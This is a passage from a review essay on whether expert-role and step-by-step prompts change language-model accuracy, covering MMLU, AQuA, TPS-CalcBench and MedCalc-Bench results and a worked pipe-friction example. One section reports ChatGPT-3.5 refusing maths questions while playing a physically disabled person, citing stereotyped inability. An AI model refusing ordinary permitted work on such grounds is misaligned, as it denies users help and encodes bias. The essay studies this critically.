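The simplest version of the teacher role, a single sentence like those most users write, scored 57.1% on AQuA, 3.6 points above the question alone. The rest of the gain came from elaborating the prompt. One addition was a line at the end of the model's acceptance of the role, inviting the student to explore the wonders of mathematics. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with that line, but this looks more like noise than a real improvement in algebra.

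A much larger follow-up, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), combined roles with step-by-step prompts in 20 models and found the same mixture of gains and odd results. The largest gain, 44 points for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, started from 23.2%, about what guessing among five options would give. The same model solved 85% of GSM8K, so the scoring program had probably misread its AQuA answers. Phi-4 14B's score on a set of science questions fell from 64.6% to 40.0% when it had a role.

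Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested expert roles without letting the model write out any steps. They asked Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, MMLU questions in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" and took whichever of the four answer letters was the most probable next token. The persona was an expert in the subject of the question, in a related subject or in an unrelated one. Of the three, the matching expert had the highest accuracy and the unrelated expert the lowest in all four areas of MMLU, averaged over six wordings of the prompt.

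This is evidence that a role can affect which answer a model selects, and the effect cannot come from extra reasoning. But the main comparison had no version without a persona. It compared the matching expert with unrelated experts and with "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". If an unrelated expert role lowers accuracy, the matching expert will score higher even when its role adds nothing to a plain question. The pattern also did not hold for every subject. In high school macroeconomics, the matching expert scored close to chance. Salewski and colleagues suggest this may be because models handle calculation-heavy questions poorly.

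In another of their experiments, ChatGPT described car models in the voices of people of different ages, and an image classifier tried to match photographs to the descriptions. The classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a 20-year-old, although ChatGPT had the same knowledge of cars throughout. A role can clearly suppress knowledge this much, but none of the three studies shows an expert role without added steps improving on an ordinary assistant by nearly as much.

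### What changes in an open-ended answer

Many technical questions, such as how to choose between two software architectures, have no single correct answer that a program can check. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (May 2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,140 such questions, covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question once without a role, once with one line such as "You are an expert economist", and twice with a detailed role prompt. The first detailed prompt was the one whose text was most similar to the question. A second model, Gemini Flash, chose the other from a shortlist.

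A model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced them. Four of the six are shown here:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 |
| One-line expert role | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 |
| Detailed role, chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 |
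| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 |

The best detailed role raised depth by 0.285 and lowered clarity by 0.346, but hardly changed accuracy. The one-line role had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers had asked for part of this change, since they wrote the detailed prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. Clarity started at 4.896, so it had almost no room to rise.

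Gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the overall scores, which were 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with the detailed role chosen by a model. (Simple averages of the six published scores put both at 4.33.) The balance depended on what the user wanted:

| Type of question | No role | One-line role | Detailed role, chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, such as whether to worry about chest pain | 4.376 | 4.387 | 4.403 |
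| Conceptual, such as how raising interest rates lowers inflation | 4.435 | 4.330 | 4.319 |

The advantage on advisory questions is only 0.027 points on a five-point scale, while the disadvantage on conceptual questions is about four times as large. The detailed role did best in medicine and psychology, where caution and structured advice are useful. The prompt without a role did best in the other four fields, including science and technology.

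Xiao and colleagues found that answers with detailed roles were substantially longer, with more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. They attribute the gain in depth more to this change of style than to better facts. Some of the added material could still be useful to an engineer, such as a note on pipe friction in a reply to the pump question.

### What a model judge can and cannot detect

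The accuracy column is weaker evidence than it looks because the judge had no answer key and no person checked its verdicts. A score near 4 means the answers looked mostly right to another language model. If both versions of an answer contained an error the judge could not spot, they would get the same score. The study also used only one answering model, a small one from 2024, and its questions were written for the experiment rather than taken from real users. A stronger model or a different judge might produce a different balance between depth and clarity.

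Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that model judges are biased towards long answers, citing earlier work by Dubois and colleagues. This bias is most likely to affect the depth score, since a longer answer has more room for detail and a judge may take length itself as a sign of expertise. The bias is less likely to explain the fall in clarity, because it would raise scores, although a judge might also rate an answer as less clear just because it is long.

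Xu and colleagues' result is more vulnerable to length bias, because GPT-4 gave a single overall preference and the expert answers were 28% longer. They randomised the order of the two answers, which controls for a bias towards the first answer but not towards the longer one.

Replacing the model judge with people would not solve the problem unless they checked the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex answers were, and found that people preferred the more assertive ones and that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors. It also offers preliminary evidence that training models on such preferences makes them more assertive.

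### Expert tone and the reader's trust

A reader who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by showing people a question with a model's answer and explanation, then asking how likely the answer was to be correct. In one experiment with 179 participants, the explanations varied in length and stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure).

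Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than answers with only a statement of certainty. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question.

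Most participants were not specialists. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy nearly matched the model's. People who ask a model to be an expert in a field they don't know are in much the same position.

Expert roles tend to lengthen answers, so they could raise trust in the same way without raising accuracy. But this experiment varied length and stated certainty, not roles, and a role could raise trust by adding length while lowering it by adding caveats. Xiao and colleagues found more caveats in answers with expert roles, and Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" sharply lowered readers' confidence.

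Other studies give mixed results on tone. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using explanations or retrieved passages remained overconfident when they judged wrongly, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions with an AI trusted an "objective" persona about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than the model's ordinary manner. A detached, professional tone may therefore reduce trust in a model during conversation, even if a long technical explanation increases it.

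## Controlled tests of expert roles on questions with checkable answers

In an early study, Kong and colleagues found that role prompts improved scores against an answer key, but the largest gains came from a scripted dialogue. Most users write a single sentence, such as "You are an expert in physics." Larger tests, each comparing such sentences with a prompt that assigned no role, have found effects close to zero and some clear losses.

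### 162 roles on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, which they revised in 2024 with newer models. They asked nine models from four open-weight families 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects under 162 roles. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and a version of each that began with "Imagine".

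No role was significantly more accurate than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered accuracy, such as the ecologist role for Mistral 7B. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, none of the 162 roles made a significant difference.

Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's own field, such as a software engineer for computer science, than with roles from other fields. Telling the model that it was talking to someone in a role worked slightly better than giving it that role, which is hard to explain if roles work by making the model write like an expert.

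Zheng and colleagues then tested whether choosing a different role for each question would improve accuracy. Always picking a role that gave the right answer would raise accuracy significantly, but they could not predict which role that would be. They tried choosing the role most similar to the question, using a classifier that identified the question's field with 78.1% accuracy, and training another classifier to predict the best roles directly. Most of these methods did little better than a random choice, and for Qwen they did worse.

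The gain from perfect selection may be mostly luck. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly under each role, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 162 roles produces the right answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶², or about 80%.

Still, changing the role affects results more than ordinary rewording does. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets.

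### Three criteria for expert roles

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 earlier papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version. Some did not test the models without a role for comparison. Another used a stronger model to process the role-playing models' answers, so the stronger model could have produced the gain.

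They then proposed three criteria for how roles should affect accuracy, each with its own metric:

1. **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with a matching expert role minus accuracy without a role. It should be zero or higher.
2. **Robustness** concerns details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour. The metric is the largest loss (or smallest gain) that any such detail causes, and it should be zero.
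3. **Fidelity** is whether accuracy rises with the knowledge that the role implies. The metric is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of roles in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. If two of three pairs are in the expected order, it is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks. The 21,575 questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They used some expert roles for every question in a task. A separate model wrote others for individual questions, with three roles of increasing specialisation for each. For a question about colliding carts, the three were experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

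Expert roles improved accuracy or had no significant effect on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. A role that never had any effect would score 100% on this measure. The best result was for Llama 3.1 70B with roles at the middle level of specialisation, which raised accuracy on 37% of tasks and lowered it on none. With the most specialised roles, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

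Averaged over all models and tasks, the fixed roles and the broadest question-specific roles had a small positive effect that was not significant. More specialised roles did produce significant gains. A regression estimated how much each attribute was worth:

| Attribute of the role | Lowest and highest level | Gain per level, in points | Lowest to highest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Physics; elastic collisions | 0.8 | 1.6 |
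| Education | Uneducated; graduate level | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Match with the question's field | Unrelated; same | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last figure agrees with the 0.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found for matching the field.

A very specific role can reveal part of the solution, so the gain from specialisation may not come from expertise. One of the examples that guided the role-writing model describes an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which specifies what to calculate. Another, for questions about a passage that contradicts real-world facts, describes an expert in using the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for doing the task. Expert roles helped on this task, or at least did no harm, in every model.

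The same pattern held for history, but in physics and engineering, expert roles either lowered accuracy or failed to improve it.

Irrelevant details did more damage. Adding a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Such details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. Larger models were no more robust.

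Some of these effects are probably due to chance, because the metric is based on the worst of 12 names or six colours. If no name had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one of 12 names would look significantly worse on about 26% of tasks. A loss of almost 30 points is too large to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect the scoring, since the researchers used text patterns to find the answers.

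Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three remedies: telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, having it answer without a role and then revise the answer in the role, and combining the two. The remedies made the two models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust while preserving the benefit of expert roles, but generally made smaller models worse.

### A study in which roles lowered accuracy

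Hu, Rostami and Thomason reported in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026) that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without an added role to 68.0% with a minimal role and 66.3% with a long one. The minimal roles were single sentences such as "You are a STEM expert." The long roles described the expert's knowledge, experience and way of working in about 150 tokens. However, a language model acting as judge rated open-ended science answers 0.60 points higher on a ten-point scale when the prompt included a long STEM role.

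Hu and colleagues tested six models, but these headline figures closely match the detailed results for just one, Qwen2.5-7B.

In their account, a model learns most of its facts during pretraining and learns to control its style later, when it is trained to follow instructions. A role activates this instruction-following behaviour, which improves the style of an answer but interferes with recall. A longer role should therefore harm recall more, as it did on MMLU.

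To test whether expertise mattered, they compared the matching expert with the average of all 12 roles in the study. These included a storyteller, a critic and a safety monitor as well as the STEM expert itself. The results for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects were:

| Model | No added role | Average of 12 roles | STEM expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.9% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
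| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 36.5% | 45.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.9% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.7% | 35.8% | 36.0% |

The STEM expert role never beat the plain prompt, and it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 19.7 points in four of the models. In three of those, the average role lowered accuracy about as much, and in Llama-3.1-8B the average role lowered it considerably more. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from adding any role at all.

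The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy did not change with the matching expert in either science and mathematics or the humanities. In this table, its overall score fell to 69.0% only because of social sciences and miscellaneous subjects, where the researchers had no matching expert and used a "helpful assistant" role. The two unchanged scores conflict with the researchers' statement that expert roles lowered accuracy in all four areas. The table may contain an error, since two scores based on thousands of questions are unlikely to both match the baseline to a tenth of a point.

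### Does instruction-following interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues' explanation predicts that any role will reduce accuracy, but other causes would produce the same result. Their roles replaced each model's default system prompt, and an unfamiliar system prompt may itself reduce accuracy. When they left the system prompt empty, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on all of MMLU fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. An empty prompt contains no instructions, so interference from following instructions cannot explain that loss. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only 0.4 points, so it explains little of that model's drop under the roles. The study did not include a neutral text of the same length as the roles, which would have helped to separate these causes.

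The two R1-Distill models, trained on R1's reasoning, also fit the explanation poorly. They refused almost none of the harmful requests in the study's safety tests, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that this training had erased earlier safety training. If harm from roles depended on strong training in following instructions, these models should have been among the least affected, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest loss in the table with a STEM expert role.

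On open-ended questions, almost any role raised these two models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 5.80 out of 10 on science questions without an added role, 6.20 with the STEM expert and 6.51 with the average role. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text caused the gain and that expertise added little.

### Formatting and the judged improvement

Unreadable answers cannot explain the losses on MMLU, because the models did not write replies. For each question, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as the answer.

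The answer format could still affect scores in a subtler way. If a role makes a model more likely to begin with an explanation, all four answer letters become improbable, and small biases between them may decide the answer. Something like this may have happened to Llama-3.1-8B in the social sciences, where the "helpful assistant" role reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Nothing in that role suggests ignorance of social science, so a fault in the test seems more likely than such a large loss of knowledge.

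This scoring method also prevents the model from working through a problem, much like a forced baseline. The MMLU results therefore show a role's effect on an immediate choice of letter, which may differ from its effect on a full reply.

The improvement in judged science answers is weaker evidence than the MMLU results because it comes from ten questions and the uncertainty is almost as large as the gain. An empty system prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.95 to 8.60, slightly more than the STEM expert role did. For Mistral-7B, the STEM expert role lowered the score from 9.05 to 8.10.

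Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to structure that the judge scores more highly, and say that the role adds no new facts. They also found that judges can score a role higher because it makes answers longer. When Mistral-7B graded its own mathematics answers, it chose the version with a mathematician role in 68 of 100 comparisons, but that role lowered an outside judge's score for its mathematics from 9.05 to 6.10.

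The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains a model to imitate its own role-based answers and adds a switch that controls when it uses this behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch routed about 94% of MMLU questions to the original model, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one found mostly neutral effects and the other found losses:

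| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, with 2 to 72 billion parameters | Six, mostly with 7 or 8 billion |
| Length of role | One sentence | One sentence to a long paragraph |
| Placement | Directly before the task | In the system prompt, before five example questions |
| Test of accuracy | 27 tasks, including mathematics | MMLU |
| Scoring | Answer taken from the written reply | Most probable letter |

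Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models is not the main reason their results differ. Low statistical power is not the reason either. Many of the 27 tasks are too small to show a loss of 2 or 3 points, but the regression over all of them showed no average loss from fixed expert roles.

Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.6 points with a minimal role and 5.3 with a long one, so length explains only part of the drop. Hu and colleagues also compared putting the role in the system prompt with putting it in the user prompt. The placement hardly mattered for Qwen, but Llama seems to have done better with the role in the system prompt.

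The scoring method alone does not seem to cause losses. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, also took the most probable option as the answer. They used a short expert role and six open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters:

| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, expert role | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% | 0.0 |
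| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% | +1.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 61.8% | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 58.9% | +0.1 |

The remaining possible explanations are the format of the test and the way it combined a system prompt, a role and example questions. No study has changed these one at a time on the same questions, so the cause remains uncertain. The largest drops in accuracy come from one experimental setup with several odd results, so they are weak evidence that "You are an expert in physics" would make an ordinary reply much less accurate.

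Zhuang and colleagues conclude, mainly from the four Qwen3 models, that stronger models benefit more from roles. The two broader studies do not support this as a general rule. Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity to roles did not grow with model size, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no significant effect of size on the benefit of fixed expert roles.

They also found that longer roles could reduce harm, the opposite of Hu and colleagues' result on MMLU. In college physics, Qwen3-4B lost 7% with a simple role, 4% with a moderately detailed one and nothing with a rich one. But the researchers chose seven subjects in which the simple role had done badly. Some of those bad results were probably due to chance, so almost any new wording would have looked better. In human aging, another of the seven, the loss was 4% with the simple role, zero with the moderately detailed one and 3%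 with the rich one.

Repeating the role had a larger effect than lengthening it. When Zhuang and colleagues combined versions of the role prompt in several languages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 78.2% to 84.7%. Repeating the prompt in a single language raised accuracy to as much as 81.5%. The repetition added no expertise, so at least part of the gain must have another cause, perhaps the extra tokens available for computation.

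### Roles with the wrong field or too little knowledge

An expert role from the wrong field usually gives only slightly lower accuracy than a matching one. Two studies put the difference at about 0.4 points. Hu and colleagues found larger gaps on science and mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.4 points higher with the STEM expert than with the average role, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.6 points higher. But neither model did better with the STEM expert than with no added role. Comparing only the two role conditions would therefore overstate the benefit of the expert role, and Salewski and colleagues' early positive result has this weakness.

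Roles that imply little education have a less consistent effect. In *Principled Personas*, the accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models rose with the role's level of education on 51% to 88% of tasks. In the smaller models and all the Qwen models, accuracy mostly did not rise with education level.

Such roles hardly affect small reasoning models. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, the British school-leaving exam. The six roles ranged from kindergartener to university teacher. In another condition, the prompt told the model to reply "idk" when a question was beyond the role's ability.

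| Model | No role, all questions | Average of six roles, all questions | Questions above the role's level | The same questions, with the "idk" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 43.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 80.2% |

The models often adopted the role's vocabulary and tone, but models playing a "kindergartener" could still solve calculus problems. Accuracy was nearly the same for all six roles, including the university teacher and the kindergartener. In Gemma and Qwen, the "idk" instruction lowered accuracy a great deal, and a worked example of how the role would reason lowered it by less. Neither had much effect on OLMo.

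These results suggest that a reasoning model works out the answer in its usual way and applies the role mainly to the wording. They do not fit the idea that the model answers as a person in that role would. However, the three models are small, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

### Stereotypes

A role can also lower accuracy when it mentions a social group. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and tested them on 24 datasets in subjects such as mathematics, physics, law and programming. One of their three prompts told the model to mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", and the other two told it to stay true to the identity.

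ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy was, on average, at least 35% lower in relative terms when it played a physically disabled person or a religious person than when it played "a human". The religious role lowered accuracy on college chemistry by 69%, though none of the identities gives a reason to answer a chemistry question differently. Playing "a human" made no significant difference compared with having no role, so the instruction to adopt an identity did not by itself cause the losses.

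For the physically disabled role, 58% of the errors were easy to see because the model refused to answer, often on the grounds that such a person could not do the mathematics. When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. The other errors looked like ordinary reasoning mistakes, so a user would be unlikely to connect them with the role. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

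GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but its accuracy still dropped on at least one dataset for 42% of the identities. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current ones. For technical questions, the practical risk comes from including a biography in the role, since personal details add nothing to the calculation and have sometimes lowered accuracy.

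### Few tests on current models

No controlled test of expert roles on technical questions appears to have covered the leading models of late 2026. The studies from September 2026 used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested personas on cultural questions in October, but its "frontier" models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much older.

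Their experiment also shows how an output limit can distort a test of roles on reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning often used up the 300 tokens allowed for each multiple-choice reply, and 11,826 of its 19,536 replies were empty. The researchers scored these as wrong, and the model's accuracy appeared to fall by 8.5 points when it had a persona. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, they raised the limit to 4,000 tokens and reran the prompts that had produced empty replies. Personas then changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

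Results from smaller models do not clearly predict how personas affect the strongest ones. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that the effects of personas on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard peaked at 7 billion parameters and were close to noise at 14 billion, whereas Zhuang and colleagues found their largest gain at 32 billion. Neither study tested a model close in size to today's leading ones, which also reason by default and have little room to improve on these benchmarks.

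## Engineering and other professional calculations

Many questions in the earlier tests have an obvious formula or list the correct answer among their options. Engineers, doctors and financial analysts, however, often have to decide which formula applies before they can calculate anything.

### Where a calculation can go wrong

Suppose the pump from the first example sends its 12 litres per second through a smooth pipe, 100 metres long and 100 millimetres wide, and the user asks how much pressure the water loses to friction. The loss is

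friction factor × (length ÷ diameter) × density × speed² ÷ 2

The friction factor depends on the flow regime, which is either laminar (the water moves in orderly layers) or turbulent (it moves in eddies). Engineers determine the regime from the Reynolds number, which is density × speed × diameter ÷ viscosity. Flow in a pipe is normally laminar below about 2,300. This water moves at 1.53 metres per second and has a Reynolds number of about 153,000, so the flow is turbulent.

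A model might instead use the well-known rule for laminar flow, 64 ÷ Reynolds number. That gives a friction factor of 0.00042 and a loss of 0.00042 × 1,000 × 1,167 = 490 pascals, which makes friction look negligible. The arithmetic and units are right, but the formula is wrong because the flow is turbulent. The turbulent friction factor is about 0.0165, so the true loss is about 19,300 pascals, some 40 times as much. This is equivalent to lifting the water another 2 metres, and it raises the pump's power from 4.2 to about 4.5 kilowatts.

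The earlier evidence suggests what each prompt could do at each stage:

| Stage | In this example | Step-by-step prompt | Expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the regime | Reynolds number of 153,000, so turbulent | May lead the model to work out the Reynolds number first | May make turbulence more likely to come up |
| Choose the formula | Turbulent friction factor | May help recall, but cannot supply a formula the model never learned | Same limit |
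| Extract the parameters | Flow, length and width from the question | Puts the values in the text for later use | No clear effect |
| Convert units | 12 litres to 0.012 cubic metres | Makes the conversion a separate step | No clear effect |
| Compute | 19,300 pascals | Should help most here | Helps only if it triggers written steps |
| Check plausibility | Compare with similar pipes | Helps if the model really checks the result | May bring up typical values |

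### Hypersonic heating and flow

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) is the most detailed test of these stages. It contains 420 problems about heating and airflow around hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. TPS stands for thermal protection system, the vehicle's heat shield. All the problems come from one graduate textbook and need no simulation software. In 170 of them, the model only has to put numbers into a single formula. The others require several linked calculations, a combination of results from different fields, or repeated approximation.

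The paper, published in April 2026, gives the number of models as 13 but reports results for 12. It also names six others excluded because of failed requests or missing answers.

Each solution received two assessments. The first compared the final number with the reference answer. GPT-5.2 came within 1% on 51.9% of the problems and within 10% on 80.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 33.6% and 61.9%.

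For the second, a model judge (Gemini 3 Pro) compared the working with a reference solution and gave it 0, 1 or 2 marks for each of eight qualities. The paper's combined score is a weighted average of these marks on a scale from 0 to 100:

combined score = 100 × sum of (weight × mark ÷ 2)

The name is misleading because the first assessment is not part of the formula. Numerical accuracy counts only through the judge's calculation mark, which has a weight of 15%.

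The researchers then added a seven-step protocol to the prompt. It told the model to identify the flow regime, justify the formula, list the parameters, check the dimensions, calculate, compare the result with known physical limits, and explain what the result means. Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined score rose by 7.2 points. The last column below applies the weights to the change in each average mark:

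| Quality | Weight | Ordinary prompt | With protocol | Points added to the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 20% | 1.62 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| Parameter identification | 15% | 1.78 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Unit consistency | 15% | 1.71 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| Calculation accuracy | 15% | 1.55 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Physical plausibility | 10% | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Stated assumptions | 5% | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
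| Interpretation of the result | 10% | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Clear presentation | 10% | 1.74 | 1.81 | 0.35 |

These contributions add up to 6.8 points, slightly less than the reported 7.2, perhaps because many of the judge's replies were cut short and included an overall score but no separate marks. Plausibility, assumptions and interpretation account for 5.3 of the 6.8 points, while formula selection and calculation together account for 0.4. The pattern was the same in DeepSeek V3.1, which gained 6.1 points, and Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 10.8. Their marks for formula selection rose by only 0.02 and 0.04 respectively.

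The researchers wrote the protocol to match the first seven qualities in the judge's rubric, which in effect gave the model the marking scheme. A model told to state its assumptions will earn more marks for stating them, even if its answer is no better. The researchers do not report how many final answers were correct under the protocol. The ordinary prompt also asked for the solution steps, so the experiment compares prescribed steps with steps left to the model, not with direct answers.

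The extra text may still be useful to an engineer. In the pipe example, the reader can catch the mistake if the reply includes the line "assuming laminar flow", but not if it gives only the answer of 490 pascals.

### Equations, training and tools

Zheng, Qiao and Huang tried four other remedies on the same model:

| Remedy | What the researchers added | Change in combined score | Change in formula-selection mark |
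|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step protocol | Instructions only | +7.2 | +0.02 |
| Retrieved equations | The closest matches from a collection of 847, with their conditions of use | +7.6 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples of choosing the right formula | +9.7 | +0.26 |
| Formula sheet | One page with the 20 most common formulas | +5.0 | +0.12 |
| Calculator | A Python program that evaluates the model's expressions | +2.7 | None |

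The remedies that supplied knowledge improved the choice of formula far more than the protocol did, at least in the results the paper reports. Fine-tuning helped most in specialised areas with few published examples. The combined score rose from 18.3 to 46.5 for viscous interaction (how the layer of slow air near a surface affects the surrounding pressure), but by only 3.2 points for simple surface-pressure formulas found in many textbooks.

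Retrieving equations reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of invented or misplaced physics by 61%. Weak models benefited most overall, with MiniMax M2.5 gaining 15.6 points compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.2.

The combined gains were smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The protocol and retrieval together raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 11.7 points, compared with a sum of 14.8. With fine-tuning as well, the increase was 17.0 points, compared with a sum of 24.5. Some overlap is inevitable because scores cannot exceed 100.

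Published figures for correct answers cover only the calculator and the formula sheet. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers within 1% of the reference rose from 33.3% to 38.1% with the calculator and to 40.5% with the sheet. GPT-5.2's share rose from 52.4% to 57.1% with the calculator and to 54.8% with the sheet. All six percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 42, which suggests that the researchers ran this test on only 42 problems. If so, the calculator raised the number of correct answers by two for each model, and the sheet raised it by three for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2. These changes are too small to show which tool is better.

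The judge adds more uncertainty. The researchers checked it against an expert on 62 solutions and estimated that a combined score could be off by 3 to 5 points. They expect differences between conditions to be more reliable than absolute scores, but they also found that the judge scored calculation and plausibility slightly too generously, which could favor longer, tidier solutions.

### Right answers with poor working

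The two assessments also show how often a model gave an answer within 10% of the reference even though the judge gave its working a combined score below 70.

| Model | Right answer, good working | Right answer, poor working | Poor working as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 12.6% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.7% | 11.9% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 62.1% | 14.3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 58.9% | 13.8% | 19% |
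| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3% | 9.5% | 40% |

The paper calls these cases "right answer, wrong reasoning", which is too strong. A solution with full marks for its formula, parameters, units and calculation gets 65 points for them. If it states no assumptions, does not interpret the result and earns nothing for plausibility or presentation, it scores below 70 even though nothing in it is wrong.

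Some of the working really was wrong, however. One problem required a proof that certain force coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached this conclusion using a theory that holds at moderate supersonic speeds but not at hypersonic ones. A program that checked only the conclusion would have accepted the proof.

### Medical scores and doses

Doctors use standard formulas to estimate kidney function, convert drug doses and score the severity of an illness. The benchmark MedCalc-Bench tests models on 55 of these formulas. The model must find the values it needs in a patient's notes and calculate the result.

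Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested separately what a model gains from having the formula and from having instructions about the steps. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, answered 1,100 cases with three prompts, and its successor GLM-4.7 answered 275 of them:

| Prompt | GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| With the formula or scoring rules | 81.5% | 85.5% |
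| With the formula and step-by-step guidance | 82.0% | 84.0% |

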